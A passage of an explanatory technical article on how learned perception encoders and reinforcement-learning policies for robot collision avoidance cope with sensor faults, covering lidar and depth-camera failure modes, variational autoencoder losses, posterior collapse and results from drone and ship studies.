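# Robustness of learned perception in reinforcement learning for robot collision avoidance

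## What is learned perception for collision avoidance, and what is sensor shift?

Collision avoidance is the part of a mobile robot's control that keeps it from hitting things on the way to a goal. The classical approach is to build a map from sensor readings, plan a path through the free space and steer along it. These steps run at different rates. For example, in a drone described in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), the 3D map updates about twice a second, the planner ten times and the flight controller 200 times.

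A learned pipeline can avoid obstacles without building a map. One neural network, the encoder, compresses a range scan (a list of distances in many directions, usually from a lidar) or a depth image (a picture whose pixels hold distances) into a short list of numbers, the latent vector. A second network, the policy, turns that vector into a motion command. In *Reinforcement Learning for Collision-free Flight Exploiting Deep Collision Encoding*, Kulkarni and Alexis (2024) chose this design for a drone because maps contain errors, miss some obstacles, and take time to build in flight.

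Both networks learn from examples, many of them from a simulator. A real sensor can give quite different readings of the same scene. The robot's safety then depends on how the networks respond to inputs unlike those they learned from.

### One control step

Kulkarni and Alexis's drone carries a forward-facing depth camera. Each image contains 307,200 distances (640 × 480 pixels), which the encoder reduces to 64 numbers. The software appends the direction and distance to the goal, the drone's velocity, tilt and rate of turn, and its previous action. The policy maps the whole list to three numbers between −1 and 1, which set the speed, climb angle and turning rate. A conventional flight controller carries out the command, and the loop repeats with the next image, about ten times per simulated second in training.

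The commanded velocity is never sideways, so the drone flies only where its camera points. This is a sensible precaution, but it makes the image almost the only source of information about obstacles. The policy has a recurrent layer that carries a little memory from step to step, but it has no map.

### How the policy learns

Reinforcement learning trains the policy by trial and error. The policy acts in a simulator and receives a number, the reward, at each step. An algorithm then adjusts the network to increase the total reward over a run. In *Variational Autoencoders for Exteroceptive Perception in Reinforcement Learning-Based Collision Avoidance* (Larsen, Barlaug and Rasheed, 2024), a simulated ship loses 1,000 points for a collision and one point for every time step, and earns points for speed, correct heading and closeness to the planned path. A ship that lay still for a full run of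 2,000 steps would lose about 2,000 points if the rewards are simply added up, twice the penalty for a collision. The designer's choice of numbers therefore determines how much risk is worth taking to make progress.

The policy works under partial observability, which means it receives sensor readings but never the full state of the world. For example, a post outside the camera's field of view is part of the state but missing from the observation. Kulkarni and Alexis write O(o | s) for the probability of observation o when the world is in state s.

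Their training algorithm is an asynchronous version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Larsen and colleagues use in its standard form. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed it to cure a known trouble: updating a policy several times on the same batch of experience can change it so much that it gets worse. PPO takes the ratio r between an action's probability under the new policy and under the old one, and an estimate A of how much better than expected the action turned out. It then maximises the average of

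min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A ).

With ε = 0.2, PPO's objective stops increasing once a good action has become 20% more likely in that round. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the clipped version averaged 0.82 and the unclipped version averaged −0.39. The formula has no term for the sensor, so PPO fits the policy to whatever readings the simulator produces.

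### Training the encoder with the policy or before it

In end-to-end training, the encoder and the policy learn together from the reward. The alternative is to train the encoder first and then freeze it while the policy learns. This pretrained encoder is often part of a variational autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct its input from the latent vector.

Kulkarni and Alexis give two reasons for using a frozen encoder. First, it can be trained on real images, which end-to-end reinforcement learning has no practical way to use. They trained theirs on 10,000 real and 21,000 simulated images. Second, engineers can check separately whether the latent vector retains information about the obstacles, instead of judging the whole system by whether it crashes. Dutta, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning*, add that freezing the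 encoder leaves fewer parameters for reinforcement learning to train. Their encoder turns a depth image of 192 × 108 pixels into 128 numbers. They trained it on outdoor and building scenes, with noise added to match that of stereo cameras.

The argument for end-to-end training is that the reward also trains the encoder, which can then learn to keep what matters for steering and discard the rest. A frozen encoder keeps whatever was useful for its own training target. *DeRep* (2026) compares several frozen encoders with one trained jointly with the policy.

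### How the sensors measure distance, and how they fail

A lidar sends out a laser pulse and times the echo. The distance is half the travel time multiplied by the speed of light. The echo from a wall 10 m away arrives after 67 billionths of a second, and a timing error of a thousandth of that changes the measured distance by a centimetre. Time-of-flight cameras use the same principle at many pixels at once. *Physical AI* (2026) explains that some of these cameras time a pulse and others measure the phase shift of modulated light.

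Stereo cameras calculate depth by comparing two images taken side by side, rather than by timing a signal. They find the same point in both images and measure how many pixels it has shifted, the disparity d. With focal length f and camera spacing B, the depth is z = fB/d, so a matching error of fixed size in pixels produces a depth error that grows with z². *Intel RealSense Stereoscopic Depth Cameras* (Keselman, Woodfill and colleagues, 2017) reports noise of 2.1 mm at one metre and 8.0 mm at two metres, close to the predicted fourfold increase. The camera could not measure depths below about half a metre.

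Stereo matching needs texture. Zollhöfer (2019), in *Commodity RGB-D Sensors*, gives a wall of uniform colour as the extreme case, because no point on it can be reliably matched to a point in the other image. Repeated patterns cause wrong matches, and darkness leaves few matches. Objects also have a "stereo shadow" around their edges, a strip with no depth data. Kulkarni, Nguyen and Alexis (2023), in *Semantically-enhanced Deep Collision Prediction for Autonomous Navigation using Aerial Robots*, had to allow for this when training on real images. Many depth cameras project an infrared pattern to supply the missing texture, but strong sunlight can overpower it. Sawant, Zanatta and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Reinforcement Learning for Navigation with Degraded Depth Measurements*, deliberately switched off their camera's projector, and on average 25 to 30% of the pixels in each flight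 were then degraded.

Sunlight also interferes with time-of-flight cameras, and dark materials return too little light to measure. At the edge of an object, one pixel may collect light from both the foreground and the background and give a distance that falls between the two, where there is no surface. Zollhöfer calls these "flying pixels".

Glass is a well-known problem for lidar because the pulse may pass straight through it. *GlassGuard* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the result for mapping, where the pane is missing from the map and the space behind it looks reachable. Fog weakens the pulse on the way out and back, by a factor exp(−2αR) at range R, where α measures the fog's density. In the densest fog that *FogDrive* (2026) simulates, with visibility of about 50 m, this formula gives an object 25 m away an echo roughly 5% as strong as in clear air. Fog also scatters light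 back to the sensor, and where this light outweighs the remaining echo, the lidar reports a point in the fog instead of the object. Dust can do the same. *Autoware in Construction* (2026) found that a lidar set to report only the strongest echo returns the dust cloud when the cloud is dense and near. Smoke and dust may also reduce the number of returns and leave stale measurements in the data, according to *When LiDAR Fades, Radar Takes Over* (2026).

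The amount of data a sensor loses depends heavily on the cause. *AVD* (2026) tested a lidar-equipped wheelchair and counted valid readings in the forward sector. Mist left 95.9% of the number recorded in clear conditions, airborne dust left 92.6%, and a thin film over the sensor's window left 76.6%. These figures count readings whether or not they came from the intended target, so they don't show how many were correct.

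For a robot, the direction of an error often matters more than its size. Glass can make an obstacle look distant or absent, so the robot may crash into it. Fog and dust can make obstacles appear in empty space, and a robot that acts on those readings brakes or swerves unnecessarily.

### What counts as a sensor shift

A sensor shift is a change, between training and use, in the readings that the same scene produces. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, give the exact form. They split one step of interaction into factors, and three of these matter most for a moving robot:

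- p(s₀), the distribution of starting states, which includes the layout of the obstacles. A change here is a scene shift.
- p(o | s), the distribution of readings in a given state. A change here is a sensor shift.
- p(s′ | s, a), the distribution of the next state after an action. Worn tyres or a heavier load change this one, the robot's dynamics.

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses driving as an example. A new city changes the starting states, weather and lighting change the observations, and a new road surface changes the dynamics. Moving from a simulator to a real vehicle usually changes all three, so it is hard to tell afterwards which change caused a crash.

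Sensor readings alone may not reveal that a sensor has changed. Wibowo and colleagues imagine an agent that starts on the left 70% of the time. Later, it starts on the left only 30% of the time, and its camera has become mirrored. "Left" still appears in 70% of the starting observations, although both the scene and the sensor have changed. The mirroring can show only when the agent moves.

A glass door can count as either a new kind of obstacle or a sensor shift. If the state includes what each surface is made of, the door is a new kind of obstacle, and the sensor responds to it as it always would. But a simulator that returns a distance from every surface has a different p(o | s) from the real sensor, so the door is a sensor shift for a policy trained in that simulator.

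Sensor shifts come in five kinds, which differ in what they do to the readings and in how researchers imitate them.

| Kind | Effect on the readings | Typical cause | Example of a simulated version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Values scatter afresh in every frame | Stereo matching error, weak echoes | Kulkarni and Alexis add noise that grows with depth |
| Missing data | Some directions or pixels have no valid distance | Glass, dark or blank surfaces, sunlight | *DeRep* sets 1, 5 or 10% of pixels to zero |
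| Persistent artefact | The same region stays wrong or empty | Film or dirt on the sensor's window | Sawant and colleagues leave patches in the image for a whole run |
| Changed geometry | Directions, range or viewpoint differ | New sensor model, shifted mounting | Kulkarni and Alexis move the camera by up to 5 cm and 3° |
| Delay | The reading describes an earlier moment | Slow processing, stale data | Kulkarni and Alexis vary the time between images |

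Noise and persistent artefacts need different remedies. Averaging ten frames from a robot at rest cuts independent noise to about a third, but it does not remove a smear on the sensor window. Delay is a borderline case. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a separate category because it concerns timing rather than the measurement itself, but delay still causes distance errors. If a robot approaches a wall at 2 m/s, a reading that is a tenth of a second old places the wall 20 cm too far away.

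Changing the sensor can cause several kinds of shift at once. *DC-Ada* (2026) treats changes in lidar ray count, range, field of view and noise level as one change in the observation model. Even cameras built for the same job have different error patterns. In *Empirical Comparison of Four Stereoscopic Depth Sensing Cameras for Robotics Applications* (2025), one camera produced points in layers at separate depths, while the others produced scattered points.

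These distinctions limit what a claim of robustness can cover. Chen and colleagues tested 17 robust learning algorithms and found that the shift a method was designed for does not reliably predict which shifts it handles well. Wibowo and colleagues mapped a selection of studies on reinforcement learning under shift and found none that tested a change in the observation mechanism. Their selection was not exhaustive, and the navigation studies in the table do test such changes, but a policy described as robust may still never have been run with a faulty sensor.

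### How software codes a missing return

A depth camera returns a special code instead of a distance where it cannot measure, as *Modelling depth for nonparametric foreground segmentation using RGBD devices* (2016) describes. A neural network needs an ordinary number in place of the code, so someone has to choose one.

The simulated ship of Larsen and colleagues illustrates why the value recorded for a missing echo matters. Its sensor measures 180 ranges r, one every two degrees, up to 150 m. The software converts each to x = 1 − r/150, so 0 means nothing is in range and 1 means a collision. A boat 15 m ahead gives x = 0.9. If the beam towards the boat returns no echo and the software records the maximum range of 150 m, then x = 0, which indicates free space in that direction. If it records 0 m instead, then x = 1, which indicates a collision.

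Filling gaps with either the maximum range or zero is unsafe in general, because gaps have different causes. The maximum range is the correct value for open water, which returns no echo, but a surface closer than the sensor's minimum distance may also leave a gap, and zero is then nearly correct. Kulkarni, Nguyen and Alexis use a mask to exclude invalid pixels from the encoder's training loss so that the network does not learn to reproduce the gaps, but the input still needs some value at those pixels.

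The convention also affects whether test results apply to other robots. *DeRep* sets 10% of pixels to zero, which tests a policy against phantom obstacles if zero means zero distance. That test is a poor guide to how the policy would perform on a robot whose driver fills missing pixels with the maximum range.

### Success, crash and timeout

Studies of collision avoidance usually count three outcomes. In the experiments of Sawant and colleagues, a run is a success if the robot comes within 1 m of the goal, a crash if it collides, and a timeout if neither happens within ten seconds. A low crash rate alone does not show that a robot navigates well, since a robot that never moves has a crash rate of zero and a timeout rate of 100%.

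Something similar happened in their simulations, which compared a policy trained only on clean depth images with one trained on damaged images that also receives a grayscale picture. With 20 obstacles in the room and patches over the depth image, the first policy never reached the goal. It crashed in 52.66% of runs and timed out in the other 47.34%. The second policy crashed more often, in 60.62% of runs, but reached the goal in 32.79%. Neither is good enough to fly with, but the crash rate alone would make the first policy look safer, so the success and timeout rates are also needed to show that it had stopped reaching the goal.

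Studies also define outcomes differently. Kulkarni and Alexis count a crash when the drone touches something, while Dutta and colleagues count one as soon as it comes within 1.25 m of an obstacle. Dutta and colleagues also allow 40 seconds instead of ten and add a fourth outcome for leaving the test area. Speed affects crash rates at least as much as these definitions do. When Dutta and colleagues raised their drone's maximum speed from 1 to 6 m/s, crashes rose from 8 to 110 in 1,000 runs. A policy that slows down when its sensor readings go bad can therefore crash less often without avoiding obstacles any better, but more of its runs will time out.

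## How does a range scan become a vector that a policy can use?

Neighbouring lidar beams usually hit the same wall, and neighbouring pixels of a depth image usually lie on the same surface. Most numbers in a reading therefore add little information to the others, so an encoder can greatly shorten the reading while keeping the layout of the scene. Controlling which details it drops is harder. Larsen and colleagues use a variational autoencoder (VAE) for their simulated ship, as do Kulkarni and Alexis for their drone. Kingma and Welling introduced the VAE in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013). Its loss function, the quantity that training minimises, largely determines which details the encoder keeps.

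### The VAE loss

A VAE consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder receives a reading x and outputs two numbers for each entry of the latent vector, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The software draws the latent vector z at random from the normal distribution with those values, written q(z|x), and the decoder outputs a reconstruction of x from z. After training, only the encoder goes on the robot.

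The loss comes from a model of how readings arise. The model draws z from a standard normal distribution p(z), with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and passes it through the decoder to produce a reading. A good model makes the readings in the training set probable, so training should increase log p(x). Computing p(x) exactly would mean averaging over every possible z, which is impractical with a neural network. Kingma and Welling therefore split log p(x) into two parts:

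log p(x) = KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x) ) + L(x).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. It is the average of log q − log p over draws from q, and it is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Bayes' rule allows p(x|z)p(z)/p(x) to replace p(z|x), and rearranging then gives

L(x) = E[ log p(x|z) ] − KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) ),

where E is the average over draws of z from the encoder's distribution. The KL term in the first equation cannot be negative, so L(x) is never larger than log p(x). Training raises L(x), which is a lower bound on the log-probability of the reading and which the software can estimate from a single draw of z.

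If the decoder's errors follow a normal distribution with variance s², then −log p(x|z) is the squared error divided by 2s², plus a constant. The KL term has an exact formula when both distributions are normal. Reversing the sign of L(x) gives the loss:

loss = Σ(x − x̂)² / 2s² + β · ½ Σ( μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ² ).

The first sum is over the readings, where x̂ is the decoder's output, and the second is over the latent numbers. The derivation gives β = 1. *Beta-VAE* made β adjustable to trade off the capacity of the latent vector against accurate reconstruction.

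A latent number with μ = 0 and σ = 1 adds nothing to the KL sum. One with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1 adds about 3.8, because it carries precise information about the reading. The encoder should therefore make a latent number more precise only when this reduces the reconstruction error by more than it increases the KL term.

Training adjusts the encoder by following derivatives, but a random draw has none. Kingma and Welling therefore write the draw as z = μ + σε, where ε comes from a standard normal distribution. The randomness is now in ε, and the derivatives of z with respect to μ and σ are 1 and ε.

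Because the VAE samples the latent vector, the decoder has to rebuild roughly the same scene from any vector near the mean μ, which encourages the VAE to place similar scenes close together. Kulkarni and Alexis also pass the sampled vector to the policy instead of μ, so the policy trains on slightly different inputs for the same image. This may make the policy less sensitive to small changes in the latent vector, but they did not compare the two options.

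### The choice of β and posterior collapse

The same value of β can give the KL term very different weight in two studies. For the drone's depth images, averaging the squared error over the pixels instead of summing it makes that term 307,200 times smaller, so the KL term counts for that much more. *Interpretable Disentangled Parametrization of Measured BRDF with β-VAE* (2022), a study of how materials reflect light, normalises β by multiplying it by the latent size and dividing by the input size, which turns its β of 12 into about 0.0002. Kulkarni and Alexis set a constant called β_norm to 3.0, while Larsen and colleagues report reconstruction errors at β = 1. These numbers do not show which of the two encoders is under stronger pressure to compress.

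If β is too large, the encoder can stop transmitting information, a failure called posterior collapse. The encoder outputs μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every reading, the KL term falls to zero, and the decoder can do no better than output the average reading. A policy that depends on a collapsed encoder receives no information about obstacles, even though its input vector still changes and looks normal if the software samples it.

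A short calculation shows when collapse sets in. Suppose the readings vary along one direction with variance λ, and x measures the distance from their average. Starting from collapse, let the encoder's mean follow the reading slightly, μ = mx with m small. The KL term then rises by βm²λ/2. With the best response from the decoder, the reconstruction term falls by m²λ²/2s². Encoding this direction therefore reduces the loss only if

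λ > βs².

In *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derive the corresponding rule for nonlinear networks at β = 1. Complete collapse occurs when s² exceeds the largest variance of the data along any direction. In their test on artificial data whose largest variance was 1, the KL term fell to zero as s² reached 1.

Collapse can also affect only some of the latent numbers. *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* (Lucas, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) studied this case in VAEs with linear networks and found that the analysis also predicted how nonlinear ones behave. For a robot, partial collapse may be the more dangerous kind because it is easy to miss. A thin pole changes few pixels and contributes little variance, so an encoder can drop it and still reproduce walls and floors well. *λ-VAE* (2026)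 lists a KL value near zero for an individual latent number as a sign of collapse, so engineers can look for unused numbers before training a policy.

Larsen and colleagues saw near-complete collapse in preliminary experiments and avoided it by choosing a suitable β. They planned to train policies with encoders at six values of β from 0 to 3 but reported no results for that comparison. Their study therefore shows that β matters for the encoder, but it does not show how β affects collisions.

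### From 180 ranges to 12 numbers

The ship's encoder receives the 180 ranges scaled as 1 − r/150, so an obstacle 30 m away becomes 0.8 and open water becomes 0.

The first layer of the encoder is a convolution. It multiplies 45 neighbouring readings by 45 learned weights, adds up the results, moves along by 15 readings and repeats the calculation with the same weights. The 45 readings are the kernel and the step of 15 is the stride. Padding adds 15 extra readings at each end of the list, so the number of outputs is

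(180 + 30 − 45)/15 + 1 = 12.

Each output covers a sector of 90 degrees, and neighbouring sectors start 30 degrees apart, so every reading contributes to three outputs. A second, fully connected layer turns these 12 outputs into the means and standard deviations of 12 latent numbers. Larsen and colleagues also tried latent vectors of 1, 2, 6 and 24 numbers, but 12 worked best. Their deeper encoder adds two more convolutions with a kernel size of 3, a stride of 1 and a padding of 1, which keep the length at 12.

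The scan is a circle, so the first and last readings in the list point in almost the same direction. Ordinary padding adds zeros at both ends of the list. On this ship's scale a zero means open water, so this would give the network 30 degrees of false free space on either side of the join. Circular padding instead copies the last 15 readings to the front of the list and the first 15 to the end, so every sector contains real measurements.

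The decoder also needs circular padding. Standard software offered no circular version of the operation that expands 12 numbers back to 180, so Larsen and colleagues wrote one. With zero padding, the reconstructed scans had visible errors near the join. Circular padding greatly reduced these errors, although Larsen and colleagues judged this by eye and gave no error figures for either version.

The training data began with 10,000 scans collected by steering the ship manually in the simulator, plus another 10,000 generated with obstacles at random positions. Rotating these scans brought the total to 60,000 and gave the encoder examples of similar obstacles in many directions.

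They also added random noise to the training scans, with a variance of 0.007 on the scaled readings. The standard deviation is about 0.084, which corresponds to 12.55 m. This is a large error for a ship trying to avoid a boat 15 m away. But if the noise is independent from beam to beam, the encoder can average much of it out. Averaging 45 readings with equal weights would reduce the standard deviation by a factor of √45, to less than 2 m. Like averaging over time, averaging across beams would do little against a dirty sensor window.

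The policy receives the 12 latent numbers together with six navigation features:

- the ship's forward speed, sideways speed and rate of turn
- its distance from the planned path, called the cross-track error
- the turn needed to head for a point further along the path
- the angle between the ship's heading and the direction of the path at that point.

The policy uses these 18 numbers to choose a forward force and a turning force. Its only information about obstacles comes from the latent vector.

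### Results for the simulated ship

Larsen and colleagues trained policies to follow a curved path among 11 fixed obstacles and 17 moving vessels. They compared shallow and deep pretrained encoders, each either frozen or trained further with the policy. Over three million training steps, all four versions completed about 95% of the path on average, and their collision rates did not differ significantly. The frozen versions stayed closer to the path. They attribute this to reinforcement learning having fewer parameters to adjust.

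They then tested both frozen encoders in 100 random scenarios, alongside a baseline whose encoder had the shallow design but learned together with the policy instead of being pretrained.

| Encoder | Collision rate (95% interval) | Cross-track error (95% interval) | Path completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow VAE, frozen | 5.0% (0.7–9.4) | 18.7 (16.6–20.9) | 96.7% |
| Deep VAE, frozen | 7.0% (1.9–12.1) | 22.7 (18.6–26.8) | 94.4% |
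| No pretraining | 4.0% (0.1–7.9) | 21.4 (18.9–24.0) | 96.4% |

The collision rates amount to five, seven and four crashes. Their intervals overlap widely, and 100 runs are too few to separate rates this close. The shallow VAE had the lowest cross-track error, but its interval also overlaps with the others. These results suggest that a frozen encoder that outputs 12 numbers worked about as well as one trained for the task, with no sign that it made the ship safer.

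The test also leaves the effect of freezing the encoder unclear, because the shallow VAE's encoder was both pretrained and frozen, and the baseline's was neither. Pretrained encoders that kept learning appear only in the training results, where the ship was still exploring.

Larsen and colleagues trained and tested the ship with the same simulated sensor, changing only the path and the obstacles in the test scenarios, so they did not test the effect of sensor shift. They added noise to the encoder's training data to make it more robust, but without test runs on altered readings, the study doesn't show whether this worked.

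### An encoder that accounts for the robot's width

Each pixel in a depth image shows how far a ray can travel before it hits something. A drone is wider than a ray, so it may hit a branch that the ray misses. The Deep Collision Encoder in *Task-driven Compression for Collision Encoding based on Depth Images* (Kulkarni and Alexis, 2023) therefore receives an ordinary depth image, but its decoder must output a "collision image", in which each pixel holds the distance the whole robot could travel in that direction.

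The authors make the collision images for training in four steps:

1. Software finds the edges of objects in the depth image and selects some of the edge pixels at random.
2. It calculates the position of each selected pixel in space and places a virtual cube of the robot's size there.
3. It renders a new depth image of these cubes, and separately moves every surface in the original image closer by half the robot's width.
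4. It compares the two results and keeps the smaller distance at each pixel.

The cubes are needed only at the edges, where the robot's width blocks directions that look free. In the middle of a wall, moving the surface closer is enough. This limits the computationally heavy rendering to a small part of the image.

The collision image makes thin obstacles much wider. For a robot 43 cm across, the size of the drone in the 2024 study, a branch 2 cm wide becomes about 45 cm wide. It then spans more than 20 times as many pixels in width, so an encoder that omits it incurs a much larger reconstruction penalty. The collision image is also simpler, because the widened obstacles hide fine detail behind them.

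The VAE loss needs little change. The collision image can replace x in the reconstruction term while the encoder still reads the original depth image, because the lower bound holds for any distribution q that supplies z. In flight, the drone does not have to find edges or render cubes, since the encoder has learned to extract the relevant information directly.

In 2023 Kulkarni and Alexis trained the Deep Collision Encoder on 70,000 simulated images of 480 × 270 pixels and tested it on 15,000 others. For comparison, they trained a plain VAE to reproduce depth images and converted its output into collision images afterwards. With 64 latent numbers, the mean squared error was 516 for the Deep Collision Encoder and 4,340 for the plain VAE. Even with 256 latent numbers, the plain VAE's error was 2,540, about three times that of a Deep Collision Encoder with 32.

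The conversion probably accounts for part of this gap. The plain VAE's error on the depth images was only 827 with 64 numbers. If its reconstruction blurs away a branch, the conversion places no cubes there, and a robot-sized obstacle disappears from the collision image. A false edge adds an obstacle where none exists. The comparison shows that the collision image is a better training target when the goal is to predict collision images, but it didn't include a policy or any flights.

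### Flying with the Deep Collision Encoder

The 2024 study by Kulkarni and Alexis connected the frozen encoder to a policy. The encoder now compressed each image by a factor of 4,800. Its training set included real images with the gaps and noise of a stereo camera, even though the policy trained entirely in simulation.

Kulkarni and Alexis leave invalid pixels out of the loss, as they did in their earlier work with Nguyen. Training then doesn't penalise the encoder for predicting a solid surface in a gap, so it can learn to fill small gaps from the surrounding pixels. The loss doesn't guarantee what the encoder will predict when an entire obstacle is missing from the image.

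They tested the policy in simulated rooms between 8 and 12 m long, with 500 runs at each level of difficulty. The number of obstacles had a strong effect:

| Obstacles | Success | Crash | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.4% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 90.6% | 6.6% | 2.7% |
| 20 | 78.5% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| 30 | 70.8% | 21.8% | 7.2% |

This test changes the scene but keeps the same simulated sensor. More than a fifth of the runs with 30 obstacles ended in a crash, even though the depth images had no unfamiliar faults. Any test of sensor shift needs this kind of baseline, because clutter alone might cause a 20% crash rate. The study does not compare its policy with one that uses a plain VAE or an end-to-end encoder, so it is unclear how much the collision image contributed to the result.

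A real drone then flew through cluttered corridors at up to 1.2 m/s and reached its goal in each of the three flights described. The depth images contained noise and invalid pixels, and the obstacles were new to the networks. The flights also tested the policy under a sensor shift, because it had been trained only on simulated images. But three successes without a competing system for comparison are weak evidence of robustness, and the number and location of missing pixels were not controlled.

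*Aerial Gym Simulator* (2025) later reused the encoder with a different image size, 848 × 480 pixels. The encoder reduces each image to 64 numbers for a new policy, which took 142 minutes to train. A real drone using this policy flew through a cluttered corridor at an average of 1.54 m/s and a maximum of 2.83 m/s, despite considerable noise in its depth images. This is evidence that the design is practical, but a successful demonstration doesn't show how often the policy fails.

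### Later changes to the reconstruction target

Both encoders described so far compress one reading at a time. When a drone turns to avoid a large obstacle, the obstacle may leave the camera's view while it is still close enough to hit. *MAVRL* (Yu, De Wagter and de Croon, 2024) addressed this by training the latent vector to reproduce past images as well as the current one.

One drone system first compresses each depth image to 64 numbers with a variational autoencoder (VAE). A recurrent network then combines the sequence of compressed images into a vector of 256 numbers. During training, a decoder learns to rebuild selected images from this vector. It can rebuild an image from 20 steps ago only if the vector still contains information about what the camera saw then. Both networks are frozen before the final policy is trained.

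One experiment compared seven choices of target, with ten policies trained for each. With the current image alone, the average success rate was 50.0%. Adding the image from 20 steps earlier raised it to 70.7%, a statistically significant difference. Adding an image from ten steps in the future instead gave 69.2%, so the benefit may not come from memory of past obstacles alone. Predicting the future image also requires information about how the scene is moving, which may help the policy in a similar way. These figures come from the best saved version of each type of policy, so they are probably somewhat higher than a fresh test would give.

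Hong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *CMRL*, combined the two ideas. Their encoder reads ordinary depth images, and the decoder has to produce collision images for the current moment and for ten steps (one second) earlier. They trained the networks among cylinders 10 to 50 cm wide, then tested them with widths from 1 cm to 5 m. Each test configuration had eight sets of 500 flights.

They also trained versions with only one of the changes, which shows what each contributes. The table gives success rates for three of the six test settings.

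| Obstacle width | Neither change | Collision image only | Past image only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 cm | 26% | 63% | 43% | 77% |
| 4–5 m | 39% | 57% | 62% | 79% |
| Mixed, 1 cm–5 m | 12% | 73% | 52% | 81% |

The collision image helped most with thin obstacles, as expected given that it widens edges. The past image was slightly better when obstacles filled most of the camera's view. These results are direct evidence that using a collision image as the target can improve a policy as well as a reconstruction. The original studies of the Deep Collision Encoder did not provide such evidence.

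Hong and colleagues also retrained MAVRL in their simulator, where it succeeded in 30% of flights among the thinnest obstacles, compared with 77% for their own system. Their version with only the past image has the same kind of target as MAVRL, yet it succeeded in 81% of flights among obstacles 1 to 2 m wide, compared with 46% for MAVRL. Other differences between the systems clearly affect the outcome, so comparing versions of one system is a better way to judge the target's value.

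All of these tests changed the size of the obstacles but not the sensor. To fly the two drones outside the simulator, both teams kept the policy unchanged but trained the encoder and the recurrent network further on real images. Yu and colleagues did so because the networks could not reliably separate obstacles from a background close behind them. Hong and colleagues used about 5,000 images from the forest where they then flew. The real flights therefore show that the encoder can adapt to a new camera and setting when it can be trained on images from them, but not whether it can cope with an unexpected change.

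*DeRep* uses two decoders. One rebuilds the depth image, and the other predicts a top-down map of the places the robot can reach and the length of the path to each. With the same encoder architecture and training images, using both decoders raised the success rate of PPO policies by 15.1 to 21.3 percentage points over depth reconstruction alone, across six test conditions that included new obstacle shapes and corrupted depth images.

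## Does a more accurate reconstruction make a safer policy?

A policy with a frozen encoder can avoid only the obstacles that the latent vector describes. A more accurate reconstruction suggests that the vector describes the scan better, but it may not make the policy safer, because reconstruction error is averaged over the whole scan and a crash may depend on a few pixels. If reconstruction error did predict safety, engineers could choose between encoders without training a policy for each one.

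### Why the loss can favour erasing a pole

Suppose a depth image is 87° wide, with values from 0 at the camera to 1 at 10 m. A pole 10 cm wide stands 5 m away and spans the full height of the image, against a plain background at 10 m. Its angular width is 0.1/5 = 0.02 radians, or 1.15°, so it fills about 1.3% of the image.

Suppose an encoder erases the pole and keeps everything else perfectly. The pole's pixels then come out as 1 instead of 0.5, and the mean squared error is

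0.0132 × 0.5² ≈ 0.0033.

Suppose another encoder keeps the pole but makes every surface look 60 cm too close. The error is 0.06 at every pixel, so the mean squared error is 0.06² = 0.0036. Training therefore favours the encoder that erases the pole. A drone using that encoder could fly into the pole, whereas the uniform error would only make a drone keep more distance than it needs.

These figures measure the pole's share of the view by angle. In the flat image of an ordinary camera, a pole at the centre takes up only 1.05% of the width, so erasing it adds even less to the mean squared error, about 0.0026. The background has a larger effect. With a wall one metre behind the pole, the error per erased pixel drops from 0.5 to 0.1, which reduces the mean squared error from erasing the pole 25-fold.

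### Giving thin obstacles more weight

Kulkarni and colleagues also changed the loss to preserve thin obstacles in the reconstruction. They labelled branches, rods and poles in the training images and multiplied the squared error at those pixels. Each pixel of an obstacle that covers p pixels gets a weight of 6,000/p, with a minimum of 15, while unlabelled pixels have a weight of 1. A pixel on a 100-pixel branch thus counts 60 times as much as a pixel on the wall behind it. Obstacles of 40 pixels or fewer get no extra weight, because they may be sensor noise.

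In the example, applying the minimum weight to the pole raises the loss from erasing it to 0.049. The uniform error now gives a loss of 0.0043, so training favours the encoder that keeps the pole.

On 2,239 simulated test images, weighting cut the error on thin obstacles from 89.51 to 22.13 but raised the whole-image error from 276.64 to 404.50. On 365 real images, it cut the error on thin obstacles from 69.16 to 28.41 and raised the whole-image error from 350.01 to 420.35. Judged only by whole-image error, the plain VAE would look better on both sets.

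Kulkarni and colleagues did not fly a drone with the plain VAE, so the effect of the weights on crashes is unknown. Their drone also did not use reinforcement learning. A network trained on examples of collisions scored 3D manoeuvres, and the drone took a safe one that led towards the goal. On the densest simulated course, it finished 12 of 20 runs, compared with 9 of 20 for a network trained end to end.

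Del Col, Karjalainen and colleagues later built a forest drone around the weighted encoder (*Deep Learning-based Robust Autonomous Navigation of Aerial Robots in Dense Forests*, 2025). The drone completed all 15 flights in each of two forests and 12 of 15 in a third with very dense underbrush. However, they also added sideways motion, a safety filter, and a step that fills missing pixels near obstacles, so it is unclear how much of the success came from the encoder.

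Weights can also depend on distance instead of labels. *Neural NMPC through Signed Distance Field Encoding for Collision Avoidance* (2025) weights the error at each pixel according to its distance so that the VAE reproduces nearby obstacles more accurately. This needs no labelling, but it gives a thin branch the same weight as a wall at the same distance.

### A better lidar reconstruction that slowed learning

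Gebauer and Bennewitz (2021), in *The Pitfall of More Powerful Autoencoders in Lidar-Based Navigation*, compared two encoders for 2D lidar, first on reconstruction and then in reinforcement learning. They had noticed that applying convolutions to the list of ranges blurs the jump in range between a pole and the wall behind it. The reconstruction contains a line of false points joining the two, like the flying pixels of a depth camera.

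To avoid this, they turn the scan into a top-down picture before encoding it:

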